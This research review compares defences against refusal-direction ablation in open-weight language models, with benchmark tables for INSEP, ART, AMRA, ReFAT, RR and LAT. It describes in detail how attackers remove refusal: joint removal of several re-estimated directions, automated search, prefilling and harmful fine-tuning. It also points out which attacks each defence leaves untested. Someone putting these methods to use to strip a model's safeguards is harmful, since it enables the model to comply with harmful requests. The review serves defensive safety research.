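Fail-closed alignment is the clearest attempt so far to train refusal to rest on several directions, and the single-direction results suggest that it largely succeeded in Llama-2 and the two Gemma models. But Coalson and Hong removed several directions together only when those directions came from the training history. When they computed directions for a separate attack, they removed one at a time. An attacker can estimate several directions on the finished model and remove them together, including any learned in the last round, which no later round tested.

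Brugere and colleagues compared seven defences, but not DeepRefusal or fail-closed alignment, and they did not test an attacker who re-optimises the direction on the hardened model. Muhamed and colleagues give a reason to expect such an attacker to matter. When they repeatedly re-estimated and removed directions from hardened versions of Llama-3 8B, the best of the trained defences they compared still had a worst-case attack success rate of 58%.

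A fair test would estimate the directions after training had finished, using prompts, layers and tokens that the defender had not used, and remove them jointly. It would also try matching whole distributions, in case the last rounds did produce a nonlinear mechanism, and check that the attacked model still answers harmless requests normally. If coherent refusals survived these attacks, the redundancy would extend beyond the directions used in training. If removing a few re-estimated directions restored compliance, ten rounds of training would have raised the number of directions an attacker must find without removing the weakness.

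## 2026: how refusal data and training objectives shape the refusal direction

ReFAT, DeepRefusal and fail-closed alignment are designed to keep a model refusing after it loses a direction that ordinary refusal training created. Other researchers have asked why ordinary training concentrates refusal in so few directions. One possible reason is that most refusals in the training data begin with the same few words. If so, developers could make ablation less effective by changing the example refusals, without removing any direction during training.

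### Why repeated openings could produce one direction

Andrey Labunets proposed this explanation in August 2026 in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, a case study of OLMo-2 1B, a small chat model from the Allen Institute for AI. The argument concerns the first token of the answer. A model scores each possible token v by taking the dot product of its last-layer activation h with a learned vector w_v, then converts the scores into probabilities p(v). If a training refusal begins with token r, the loss on that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to h is:

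g = −w_r + sum over all tokens v of p(v) w_v

Reducing the loss pushes h towards w_r and away from the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", every example pushes h towards the same vector. The push away from the expected tokens varies between prompts, but unless it cancels the shared push, the combined pushes have largely the same direction. Refusals with different openings push h towards different vectors.

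Labunets measures this concentration by stable rank. Suppose a matrix has one row for each prompt, and its singular values are σ₁, σ₂ and so on, from largest to smallest. The square of each singular value is the rows' total squared length along one of a set of perpendicular directions. The stable rank is:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

Singular values of 4, 1 and 1 give a stable rank of (16 + 1 + 1) / 16 = 1.125, which is close to one-dimensional. Values of 3, 3 and 3 give 27 / 9 = 3. Removing the leading direction leaves 11% of the total squared length in the first case and 67% in the second. A higher stable rank could therefore make refusal harder to disable by removing one direction, although an attacker who removed all three would leave nothing in either case.

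The stable rank of the opening tokens is the number of refusals divided by the count of the most common opening token. This follows from representing each refusal as a matrix row with a 1 in the column for its opening token and 0 elsewhere, which makes the squared singular values equal to the token counts. The stable rank is 1 for 80 refusals that all begin with "I", and 16 if 16 openings are equally common. If 40 of the 80 begin with "I", it is 2, however varied the others are. Adding a few unusual refusals to a standard set would therefore change the stable rank very little.

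Labunets then checked whether training on refusal openings moves activations along the refusal direction. For each of 60 harmful prompts, Labunets took one tiny training step towards a chosen opening and recorded how the activation changed. At a middle layer, steps towards refusals moved activations along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards compliant answers or random English words moved them the opposite way. These changes had stable ranks of about 1 to 3, as did the harmful activations measured from the harmless average.

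The leading direction of the changes only partly matched the refusal direction. Across seven sets of prompts, the average absolute cosine between them was 0.56, so about 31% of the leading direction's squared length lay along the refusal direction. The steps also started from a finished chat model, so they show how further refusal training would move its activations, which may differ from how the refusal direction first arose.

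Released checkpoints from earlier in OLMo-2's training provide some evidence about where the refusal direction comes from. Labunets found no effective refusal direction in the base model, but found one after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example answers. Later stages hardly changed the direction or the stable rank, yet ablating the direction after those stages removed considerably more refusals. Stable rank therefore can't be the only thing that determines how vulnerable a model is.

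### Fine-tuning on varied openings

In the most direct test, Labunets fine-tuned five copies of the model to refuse 40 chemistry questions that it normally answers. The refusals used to train each copy had 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different openings, each equally often. Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions. Copies trained on more openings had a higher stable rank, especially in middle and late layers, and ablating the difference in means removed fewer of their refusals.

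The study also tracked the effect of ablation throughout training in two of the copies. Ablation lowered the refusal rate by at most 0.55 with 8 openings and 0.375 with 16, or 22 and 15 of the 40 questions. A difference of 7 questions would be weak evidence without the trend across all five copies. In both runs, ablation had its greatest effect soon after refusal became common and a smaller effect later, so the length of training may matter as well as the variety of openings.

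In another experiment, Labunets left the model unchanged and varied the prompts. Each set contained 80 harmful prompts, chosen so that their refusals in the source data had more varied openings from one set to the next. As the openings became more varied, the stable rank rose and ablation became slightly less effective. But the sets contained different prompts, so more varied subject matter could have produced the same pattern. The model's own refusals also remained much less varied than those in the data.

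In all these tests, the attacker estimated one direction from the same prompts used to measure its effect, which favours the attacker. But Labunets did not test removing several directions, the obvious response to a higher stable rank. Labunets concludes that varied openings are unlikely to be a complete defence.

The three Llama-2 models that Abbas and colleagues measured in 2025 allow a rough check on models trained for robustness. If the reported explained-variance shares are squared singular values divided by their total, the stable rank is one divided by the first component's share. Abbas and colleagues did not calculate it, but their shares give about 1.9 for latent adversarial training (LAT), 2.0 for the undefended model and 2.3 for embedding-space training. The models' resistance to ablation of their own refusal directions increases in the same order. These are only three points,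 though, and the order of resistance changes if each model is tested with the most damaging direction tried on it. Stable rank also does not reflect the fourfold growth in LAT's second component, because it depends only on the first component's share.

### Longer refusals that explain themselves

In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025), Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues had already tried changing the refusals used in training. They suspected that short, formulaic refusals leave a concentrated signal that is easy to remove. Their method, Extended-Refusal, trains a model to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse explicitly, then explain the ethical reasons. They used GPT-4o to write such responses to 4,289 harmful prompts and added 5,711 ordinary instructions with helpful answers.

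After fine-tuning, the researchers estimated new refusal directions in each hardened model at every layer and at several token positions. They chose the direction whose removal reduced refusal most while keeping more than 70% of responses coherent. The test set had 550 harmful questions, and another language model judged the responses. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refused before ablation | Refused after ablation | Coherent after ablation | MMLU before and after ablation |
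|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0 | 20.7 | 100.0 | 47.5, 46.8 |
| Llama-2 7B with Extended-Refusal | 100.0 | 92.7 | 89.1 | 46.4, 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1 | 15.1 | 100.0 | 65.6, 64.0 |
| Qwen2.5 3B with Extended-Refusal | 100.0 | 90.9 | 98.7 | 65.0, 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8 | 13.6 | 100.0 | 60.9, 59.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B with Extended-Refusal | 100.0 | 96.7 | 96.2 | 59.6, 54.4 |

These results are strong even though the attacker re-estimates the direction, so testing only an outdated vector can't explain them. Incoherent output doesn't explain them either, because about 82% of the hardened Llama-2's responses would still be coherent refusals even if the judge had counted every incoherent response as a refusal.

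The judge classified responses as safe or unsafe, and an Extended-Refusal model has learned to start with harmless background information. If ablation removed the explicit refusal but left a general overview, the response could still count as a refusal. The researchers would need to count explicit refusals separately to rule this out.

They also lacked a control trained on the same prompts with short refusals, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from the longer format and how much from the extra training. This control matters because ordinary refusal training gave Llama-3 strong protection against ablation in Coalson and Hong's tests but almost none in *Beyond Surface Alignment*.

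Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the robustness to a refusal signal spread over more dimensions. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average harmful and harmless activations at the last layer. Ablation reduced this distance by 38% in the undefended Qwen2.5 1.5B and by 13% in the hardened version. In Llama-2, the reductions were closer, at 26% for the undefended model and 18% for the hardened one. The distance that remains after ablation may reflect subject matter as well as refusal, and it doesn't show how many directions an attacker would have to remove.

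Under Labunets's account, stable rank would be higher here, because an overview of phishing and an overview of shoplifting begin with different words. But the delay before the refusal may matter more than the variety of openings. An Extended-Refusal model doesn't have to begin refusing with its first token, so it could form much of its refusal signal while writing the overview, and a direction estimated just before the answer could miss that signal. Measuring stable rank in these models, and estimating directions from the answer as well as the prompt, would help separate the two explanations.

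### Comparing training objectives

The training objective can also affect the refusal direction. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (September 2026), Nguyen, Dras and Naseem compared three objectives on Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen3 8B. None of the three is adversarial training. Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate example answers. A reasoning-augmented version precedes each answer with an explanation of whether the request is harmful. Preference optimisation, here ORPO, makes a chosen answer more likely relative to a rejected one.

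In every model, the supervised and preference directions were more similar to each other than either was to the reasoning direction. In Gemma, the cosine between the supervised and preference directions fell from 0.8 to 0.72 across the late layers. At 0.72, removing one direction from the other leaves about 48% of the other's squared length. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, because repeated estimates of the same direction usually had cosines above 0.9.

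Nguyen and colleagues attribute these differences to the objective rather than the data, but the data were not fully matched. The two supervised methods used the same 16,000 everyday prompts and 4,000 safety prompts. Preference optimisation needed pairs of answers, so the team matched the 4,000 safety prompts with the original collection they came from, which gave a training set of 11,179. This mismatch weakens the comparison between supervised and preference training, but it strengthens the finding about reasoning. The directions from the two supervised methods were less similar than those from supervised and preference training, even though only the supervised methods shared the same training prompts. If a model has learned to reason first, its refusal may not yet be determined by the end of the prompt.

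The researchers then steered the models towards refusal at five layers while the models answered 250 jailbreak prompts. The table compares no steering with the strongest steering, mostly at the layers where the refusal direction was largest relative to the activations. All figures are percentages.

| Model and objective | Attack success rate before and after | MMLU before and after |
|---|---|---|
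| Gemma-2 9B, supervised | 43.2, 35.2 | 52.5, 53.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B, with reasoning | 36.0, 17.2 | 43.0, 42.5 |
| Gemma-2 9B, preference | 3.2, 2.8 | 45.0, 47.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, supervised | 32.8, 5.6 | 59.0, 30.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, with reasoning | 32.4, 30.8 | 64.5, 59.0 |
| Qwen3 8B, preference | 16.4, 7.6 | 49.5, 34.0 |

Resistance to steering depended on the model as well as the training objective. The version trained on reasoning was the easiest of the three to steer in Gemma but the hardest in Qwen. Steering hardly changed Gemma's preference-trained version, but that version already blocked nearly all the jailbreaks. In Qwen, much of the apparent gain in safety came with a large loss of general ability, so some attacks may have counted as blocked only because steering had damaged the model's answers. Llama-3.1 lost even more ability, scoring between 0 and 4% on MMLU at half the maximum steering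 strength.

Nguyen and colleagues steered the models away from refusal to reduce over-refusal, although this is closer to what an attacker would do. In the preference-trained Gemma, steering lowered the refusal rate on harmless requests from 31.6% to 20.4%, while the attack success rate rose only from 3.2% to 4.0%. In the supervised Qwen, the refusal rate fell from 63.6% to 44.0%, and attack success rose from 31.2% to 39.6%. The small rise in Gemma might indicate more robust refusal, but the researchers did not test ablation, which is a much stronger attack than limited steering.

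### Conflicting results on reasoning models

Some released models appear to resist ablation even though nobody trained them to. For safety, OpenAI trained its reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B with deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety policies before answering. This training did not rely on circuit breakers, LAT or ReFAT. Yet in tests by Reblitz-Richardson, ablating the usual end-of-prompt direction coherently changed only 4% of the model's refusals, and ablating a direction from the last token of the reasoning changed none.

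Yamaguchi and colleagues found almost the opposite on the same model. The table shows the percentage of 487 held-out prompts that counted as refused before and after ablation. The last column comes from a smaller test of 24 prompts that all four models normally refuse.

| Model | No ablation | Direction from the reasoning | Direction from the end of the prompt | Unfinished outputs with each direction |
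|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 38.7 | 0.4 | 10.1 | 2.6, 1.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 29.8 | 3.9 | 4.1 | 2.4, 1.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.0 | 7.5 | 8.5 | 2.7, 0.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4 | 3.5 | 7.0 | 4.1, 39.9 |

Part of the conflict comes from the scoring. The team averaged up to 25 outputs per prompt on a compliance scale from 0 to 1, with unfinished outputs scored 0, and counted a prompt as refused if the average was below 0.4. If 60% of the outputs for a prompt complied fully and the other 40% never finished, the average would be 0.6 and the prompt would not count as refused. There can therefore be many unfinished outputs behind the 7.0% figure. But on the smaller test, about 60% of the outputs from GPT-OSS with the end-of-prompt direction finished, and nearly all of those scored highly, which is still far more than 4%.

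The ablation procedure may explain more of the gap. Yamaguchi and colleagues chose the source layer whose direction worked best while keeping most outputs coherent, then removed that direction at every layer. Reblitz-Richardson edited only one layer in three ordinary chat models. This eliminated refusal in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 but reduced it only from 90.0% to 47.5% in Llama-3.1 8B. If GPT-OSS received the same single-layer edit, later layers could have restored the signal.

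Small changes to the ablation procedure can greatly change the results. In OLMo-3, Reblitz-Richardson also removed the direction from one layer's output instead of editing that layer's weights. Of the model's responses to 100 harmful requests, 17 changed from refusal to compliance and 33 changed from compliance to refusal. The 4% result for GPT-OSS is therefore better evidence about one form of ablation than about the model's resistance to ablation in general.

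Refusal in GPT-OSS still seems harder to isolate than in the chat models that Arditi and colleagues studied in 2024. Refusal directions from the prompt and from the reasoning had low cosine similarity. Whether the model refuses also depends on what it writes while it reasons. When Yamaguchi and colleagues generated several answers from the same prompt, compliance scores had an average standard deviation of 0.045, which fell to 0.003 when they also fixed the reasoning. A model that can decide during its reasoning has more opportunities to recover from a change at the end of the prompt.

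Resistance also varies between generations of released models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* reports that, after direction-based removal of refusal, the remaining refusal rate was 36.9 percentage points higher in a newer OLMo model than in its predecessor. The rate was 10.7 points higher in Qwen, 4.7 higher in Gemma and 1.2 lower in Mistral Small. With a margin of error of about 15 points, only the OLMo increase is clear. When a new model with an added defence keeps refusing after ablation, some of that resistance may have been present before the defence was added, so researchers need to run the same attack on the undefended version.

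## November 2026: seven defences compared under the same attacks

Developers had usually tested their defences against one kind of ablation, on a few models, and compared them with a few others. In November 2026 Brugere and colleagues published a comparison of seven defences under the same attacks. They retrained the defences on eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters, from the Llama, OLMo, Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and Phi families.

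Three of the seven defences are representation rerouting (RR), targeted latent adversarial training (LAT) and refusal-feature adversarial training (ReFAT). Booster aims to resist harmful fine-tuning. ART trains a model against a simulated weight edit, and AMRA disguises the refusal signal. INSEP, the team's own method, makes harmful and harmless activations hard to tell apart along the refusal direction.

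Four of the five attacks edit the weights: ablation of the difference in means, Marshall and colleagues' corrected version of it, Piras and colleagues' method of removing several related directions, and an automated search over many possible ablations. The fifth, prefilling, does not change the weights. The team trained each defence three times with different random seeds and repeated the first three attacks three times on each result, which gave 33 measurements of harm for each defence on each model.

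### How a broken model can score well

Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1 for how far an answer complies with a harmful request. A refusal scores low, but so does nonsense or an evasive reply. Brugere and colleagues therefore had a second model judge whether answers were coherent, whether they addressed the question directly, and how often the defended model refused harmless requests. They measured general knowledge with MMLU and combined everything into one score:

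composite = (1 − mean harm) × min(coherence, directness, 1 − over-refusal) × min(1, MMLU / MMLU of the undefended model)

The formula uses the lowest of the three quality scores, so a model can't make up for incoherent answers by rarely refusing harmless requests. For example, RR's harm on Mistral 7B was .010 after ablation and .011 on average over the five attacks, the lowest of any defence on that model. But its coherence was .621, and its MMLU score was 95% of the undefended model's. Its composite is therefore .989 × .621 × .95, or about .58, which is lower than INSEP's and ART's.

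Other defences had more extreme failures. LAT reduced mean harm to .003 on Llama-3.2 1B, but the model refused about 87% of harmless requests. AMRA reduced mean harm to .007 on Gemma-2 2B, but only 17% of that model's answers addressed the question.

ART's failure on Llama-3.2 1B was less obvious, because the model's replies were fluent. In a sample of 500 replies to harmful requests, a search for stock phrases found only eight refusals. The team manually checked the replies where this search and the judge disagreed, and classed 163 as evasive non-answers, such as claims not to understand the question. When they asked the model to continue or repeated the request, none of the 163 led to a harmful answer, so the model was safe on these requests without refusing them.

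The team appears to have measured the composite's quality scores on the defended model before any attack, since it repeated them for each training seed but not for each attack seed. The composite would therefore show when a defence itself breaks the model, but not when the model breaks only after an attacker edits it.

### Results on Qwen2.5 7B

The table gives harm on Qwen2.5 7B after each attack. The quality column is the lowest of the three quality scores.

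| Defence | Ablation | Corrected ablation | Several directions | Automated search | Prefilling | Quality | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | .801 | .576 | .197 | .847 | .101 | .949 | .471 |
| RR | .797 | .582 | .198 | .909 | .098 | .950 | .459 |
| ReFAT | .734 | .769 | .604 | .847 | .528 | .961 | .291 |
| LAT | .608 | .109 | .192 | .862 | .002 | .833 | .517 |
| Booster | .432 | .171 | .335 | .770 | .200 | .949 | .551 |
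| ART | .160 | .374 | .321 | .598 | .302 | .942 | .607 |
| INSEP | .052 | .056 | .076 | .171 | .022 | .936 | .864 |
| AMRA | .041 | .046 | .064 | .048 | .117 | .527 | .416 |

RR's results are almost the same as those with no defence, even under prefilling, the kind of attack it should handle best. The most likely explanation is that training at the default settings hardly changed the model. LAT did change the model, since prefilling almost never worked, but ablation still produced a harm score of .608. Apparently, the model's refusals still depended on the refusal direction even after it learned to recover from a harmful opening.

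A test with only one attack could have produced a very different ranking. LAT looks much stronger than ART under corrected ablation, but much weaker under plain ablation. AMRA had the lowest harm on four of the five attacks, but about half of its answers were incoherent or missed the question.

### Results across eight models

| Defence | Mean composite | Composite using the most harmful attack | Mean harm after ablation | Models where the mean-harm composite was below the undefended model's |
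|---|---|---|---|---|
| INSEP | .799 | .741 | .080 | 0 of 8 |
| RR | .563 | .323 | .281 | 3 of 8 |
| ART | .556 | .403 | .368 | 2 of 8 |
| LAT | .517 | .215 | .436 | 2 of 8 |
| Booster | .474 | .225 | .353 | 3 of 8 |
| Undefended | .469 | .170 | .455 | – |
| ReFAT | .391 | .230 | .643 | 5 of 8 |
| AMRA | .378 | .326 | .126 | 4 of 7 |

AMRA has one model fewer because it could not edit Phi-4, which stores some of its attention weights in a combined form.

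ReFAT scored lower than the undefended version on five of the eight models when the composite used the average over attacks, but higher on seven when it used the most harmful attack. The second comparison is closer to the real risk because an attacker can choose the best attack, although a worst-case composite of .230 is still poor.

The two comparisons differ partly because simple ablation barely worked on some undefended models. It produced harm of .097 on Phi-4 and .121 on Gemma-2 2B, compared with .840 and .847 for the automated search. Coalson and Hong had reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 91% on Gemma-2 2B by ablating a single difference-in-means direction. They used different requests and judges, but the gap suggests that the benchmark's simple ablation was weak on that model.

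The choice of token helps explain this. The standard attack took its direction from only the last token of the prompt. On the undefended Llama-3.2 1B, that direction gave harm of .453, while a direction from the second-to-last token gave .763. Low harm after the standard attack is therefore weaker evidence of protection than it looks, for INSEP and the other defences alike.

### INSEP: shrinking the separation

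INSEP works on the quantity that ablation depends on, the separation between harmful and harmless activations along the difference-in-means direction. If p is an activation's position along that direction, Brugere and colleagues define separability as:

separability = (mean p on harmful prompts − mean p on harmless prompts)² / (variance of p on harmful prompts + variance of p on harmless prompts)

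With a gap of 4 between the means and a variance of 1 in each class, separability is 16 / 2 = 8. If training reduces the gap to 1 and leaves the variances unchanged, separability falls to 1 / 2 = 0.5. A gap of 4 with variances of 16 also gives 0.5, so training can also lower the score by spreading each class out. Shrinking every activation would not lower it, because the gap and the spread would shrink by the same factor.

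At each training step, INSEP draws a batch of harmful and harmless prompts and selects the subset that is easiest to separate. It estimates a new direction from that subset and updates a small set of added weights to reduce separability in the layer where it is highest. Other terms in the loss preserve the original model's refusals and its answers to harmless requests, and train the model to refuse after a compliant opening. Without these terms, the model could satisfy the objective by no longer distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

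On Qwen2.5 7B, the team retrained INSEP without parts of the method. Removing both the separability objective and the search for separable prompts raised harm after ablation from .052 to .430 and lowered the composite from .878 to .692. This is good evidence that reducing separability protects against ablation. But the reduced version's composite was still higher than the .607 of ART, the best of the other six defences on that model, so some of INSEP's lead comes from its other training terms. Removing only the term for harmless answers lowered harm after ablation from .052 to .030, but made about 40% of answers incoherent.

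### What changes inside the INSEP model

In layer 8 of Llama-3.2 1B, the squared distance between the harmful and harmless means fell from 5.06 to 0.05 after training. A random harmful prompt lay further along the estimated direction than a random harmless one 99.7% of the time before training and 48.8% of the time afterward, which is about chance.

The total distance between the means at that layer fell from about 2.2 to 0.2. The gap between the means along any one direction can't exceed the total distance, so the average signal along the old refusal direction must have shrunk too. The drop also rules out simple masking at that layer, because a large decoy signal would have increased the total distance.

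A linear classifier that accounted for the spread of the activations could still separate the two classes almost perfectly. This result is compatible with the LEACE theorem because the means were close but not equal. A gap of 0.2 is easy to detect along an axis where activations vary by only 0.04.

The team then ablated the direction this classifier used. In the undefended model, this gave harm of .395, compared with .540 for ablating the difference in means. In the INSEP model, the figures were .036 and .032, so refusal did not depend on either direction alone. The classifier's direction already separated the prompts at the first layer, so it probably reflects their topics, and its survival doesn't show that the harmfulness direction survived.

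INSEP seems to have made refusal depend on something that a single mean difference does not capture. This could be variation among harmful prompts, a signal that later layers rebuild, or a nonlinear mechanism, and the experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities. Removing several related directions was the most harmful attack on INSEP for four of the eight models, which suggests that some of the remaining mechanism is linear.

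### How far to trust INSEP's lead

Brugere and colleagues include their own method, INSEP, in the comparison, and some of their choices favour it. The prompts that the attackers use to estimate directions come largely from the same collections as INSEP's training prompts, although the test requests do not. When the team estimated the direction from different prompts on Llama-3.2 1B, harm after ablation stayed low, at .033, compared with .489 for the undefended model. This result is reassuring, but the team ran the check on only one small model.

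Unlike most of the other defences, INSEP also trains against compliant openings. Leaving prefilling out of the composite hardly changes the averages, with INSEP at .789 and ART, now second, at .540. On Mistral 7B, however, ART moves slightly ahead of INSEP.

An attacker who searched over layers and the last five tokens did better against INSEP. On Llama-3.2 1B, the worst-case harm was .328, compared with .795 for the undefended model. A version of INSEP trained at all five tokens reduced it to .133 but needed more than three times as many training steps.

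The most important attack missing from the comparison is optimising a direction on the finished model, as Wollschläger and colleagues did on undefended models. INSEP hides the difference in means, but an attacker can still search for whatever the model now uses. Attackers can also use harmful fine-tuning. On Llama-3.2 1B, 100 training steps brought INSEP to a harm score of .717, almost the same as the undefended model's .727, and none of the other defences did much better.

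### ART: training against a simulated edit

Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, introduced abliteration-resistant tuning, or ART, after finding that models hardened against harmful fine-tuning were still easy to abliterate. Like ReFAT, ART trains a model with its refusal direction removed, but it edits the weights of one layer instead of changing activations across many. At each step, it computes a direction for every layer and finds the layer where removing it makes harmful answers most likely. It then calculates a loss on the edited copy:

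robustness loss = −log(prediction loss on the harmful answer)

If the prediction loss on a harmful answer rises from 1 to 4, the robustness loss falls from 0 to about −1.4. ART updates the original model using the gradient from the edited copy, and adds a second term to preserve the answers the developers want.

ReFAT's loss trains the model to refuse, whereas ART's robustness loss only trains it to make the harmful answer unlikely. Any other text satisfies ART's robustness loss, including a claim not to understand, which may explain the evasive replies from Llama-3.2 1B.

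On Gemma-3 1B, ART reduced abliteration's attack success rate from 93% to 49%, while refusals of harmless requests rose from 0% to 11%. On Llama-3.1 8B, abliteration's success rate fell from 99% to 65%, and ART gave no protection against fine-tuning. Kuo and colleagues counted a request as answered if any of many edited copies of the model answered it, which is much harsher on the defence than a test where the attacker must choose a single edit.

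ART's average in the benchmark reflects its settings as much as the method, because its results depended heavily on the learning rate, which sets how much each training step changes the weights. The published rate was meant for training all of a model's weights, and was too low for the small adapter that Brugere and colleagues trained. When they raised it, harm after ablation fell from .452 to .027 on Llama-3.2 1B and from .801 to .160 on Qwen2.5 7B. They kept the published rate on the other six models, and ART did worse than no defence on five of them.

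### AMRA and DDO: changing the estimate without moving refusal

Two other defences edit the weights so that an attacker estimates the wrong direction. Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, introduced AMRA, which replaces the refusal signal with random vectors called aliases. If r is the refusal direction, a is an alias and y is what a component would have written to the residual stream, the edited component writes:

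y' = y + (a − r)(r·y)

Suppose r is (1, 0), the alias is (0, 1.6) and the component would have written (4, 0). The edited component writes (0, 6.4) instead. AMRA then corrects the matrices that read from the residual stream so that later layers respond roughly as they did to the original signal. Refusal works much as before, but its signal now lies along the alias instead of r.

In this simplified case, an attacker who re-estimated the direction would find the vertical axis and could remove the signal again. AMRA edits many layers, and if each layer has its own alias, removing a single direction will leave much of the signal in place. Truong tested only standard ablation, and describes the method as making refusal harder to locate rather than stronger.

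AMRA raised Gemma-2 9B's refusal score after ablation from −16.0 to −1.3 (higher means more refusal), though its accuracy on school mathematics fell from 56% to 34%. Llama-3 8B's score after ablation rose less, from 5.7 to 7.8. The undefended Llama had scored 10.0 before ablation, so the attack had removed less than half of its score. In the benchmark, AMRA moderately protected Llama-3.2 1B and Mistral 7B with little loss of quality, but it badly damaged several other models.

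Muhamed and colleagues took the opposite approach with Decoy Direction Optimization (DDO), which leaves the refusal signal alone and adds a much larger one beside it. Each edited neuron measures an activation's component along the refusal direction, a, and writes a decoy whose size is proportional to:

a² / (1 + e^(−a))

The formula omits two adjustable strengths. For large positive a, the decoy grows roughly with the square of the refusal signal. If harmless prompts have a = 1 and harmful ones have a = 4, the decoys are about 0.7 and 15.7. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is then 3 for the refusal signal and about 15 for the decoy, so the decoy dominates the difference in means and masks the refusal signal.

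AMRA and DDO show that the estimated direction can change greatly because of a new representation or an added distraction, without any new mechanism for refusal. Both protect a model only if the attacker lacks the original. Brugere and colleagues did not include DDO, which appeared after they ran their tests.

### Why studies disagree about ReFAT

ReFAT gave strong protection against ablation in Yu and colleagues' tests, but Coalson and Hong could not reliably reproduce its results, and it gave little protection in the benchmark. Differences between the models tested explain only some of this gap, because the results also differed on Mistral 7B models. Yu and colleagues used ReFAT to cut the attack success rate by about three quarters, while Brugere and colleagues reduced harm only from .720 to .588.

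Reimplementation probably matters more. Brugere and colleagues rebuilt ReFAT without public code and took their refusal data from BeaverTails instead of the circuit breaker data. Their version made seven of the eight models more vulnerable to prefilling. Prefilling does not remove the refusal direction, so this suggests the training weakened refusal in general.

Default settings are a less likely explanation. The team tried 100 combinations of settings on Qwen2.5 7B, and the best ReFAT model they reported had a composite of .398, below the undefended model's .503 in the same test. But the search did not vary the training data, so the data could still be the cause.

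The results also depend heavily on the strength of the attack. Muhamed and colleagues tested a ReFAT version of Llama-3 8B. They describe it as publicly released, but its origin is unclear because neither of the other two teams found official code. Standard ablation succeeded on 4.4% of requests, compared with 85.1% for the undefended model. Repeatedly re-estimating and removing directions succeeded on 60%, and the automated search succeeded on 85.3%, almost as often as on the undefended model. The same weights can therefore appear very robust or barely protected, depending on whether the attack resembles the one used in training.

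### RR and LAT in other models

Muhamed and colleagues also compared the defences across six model families. They first tried three to five settings for each trained defence on every model except Llama-3. The table gives the ASR of standard ablation, in percent. The last column is the percentage of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the LAT model answered.

| Model | Undefended | RR | LAT | ReFAT | DDO | Harmless requests answered with LAT |
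|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 85.1 | 1.1 | 6.8 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 20.8 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 84.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.7 | 77.6 | 0.0 | 8.4 | 8.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 66.5 | 65.0 | 0.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 | 51.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.3 | 35.2 | 4.2 | 57.6 | 0.0 | 63.6 |
| GLM-4 9B | 87.0 | 6.5 | 59.2 | 52.9 | 2.0 | 84.4 |

RR's results agree better across studies than the averages suggest. RR did almost nothing for Gemma-2 9B here, or for Gemma-2 2B, Qwen2.5 7B or Qwen3 14B in the benchmark. Truong also found no benefit from circuit breakers on Gemma-2 9B. RR had much more effect on Llama-3 8B here and on Llama-3.2 1B in the benchmark. The exception is Truong's Llama-3 8B, where circuit breakers made no difference after ablation. That model predicted ordinary text almost exactly as well as the undefended one, so the training may have changed very little.

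RR strongly affects Mistral 7B, but the effects differ between studies. Ablation succeeded on 35.2% of requests in one study but almost never in the benchmark, where the model was often incoherent even before the attack. Piras and colleagues had found the published RR version partially vulnerable, but there is a similar question about incoherent text in their results.

A tuned version of RR gives clearer evidence about the refusal direction. Brugere and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings on Qwen2.5 7B and obtained a model with a coherence of .959 and a harm score of only .013 under prefilling. Plain ablation still produced a harm score of .824, slightly more than in the undefended model. If rerouting were a separate safeguard, it should have blocked those answers once refusal was gone. In this model, ablation seems to have disabled both, perhaps because rerouting relied on the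 refusal direction. The result comes from a single training run.

That model's harm was only .018 under corrected ablation and .011 under the automated search. These attacks are unlikely to have left refusal intact, since plain ablation removed it easily. They may instead have damaged the model's answers, particularly as the automated search selects for fewer refusal phrases and not for harmful content. The low figures are hard to interpret without quality scores for the attacked model.

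LAT's results differ partly because researchers have used the name for different methods. Abbas and colleagues studied the untargeted version on Llama-2, and Muhamed and colleagues cite that version for their LAT models. Brugere and colleagues used the targeted version, as did Coalson and Hong.

Over-refusal accounts for much of the rest. In Coalson and Hong's tests on Llama-3 8B, the LAT model answered 60% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, and ablating the difference in means succeeded on 51.5% of harmful requests. In Muhamed and colleagues' tests, the model answered only 20.8% of the harmless requests, and ablation succeeded on 6.8% of the harmful ones. In the table above, GLM-4 was the only LAT model that still answered most of the harmless requests and did so at close to its normal rate. It was also the only one on which ablation succeeded more than half the time.
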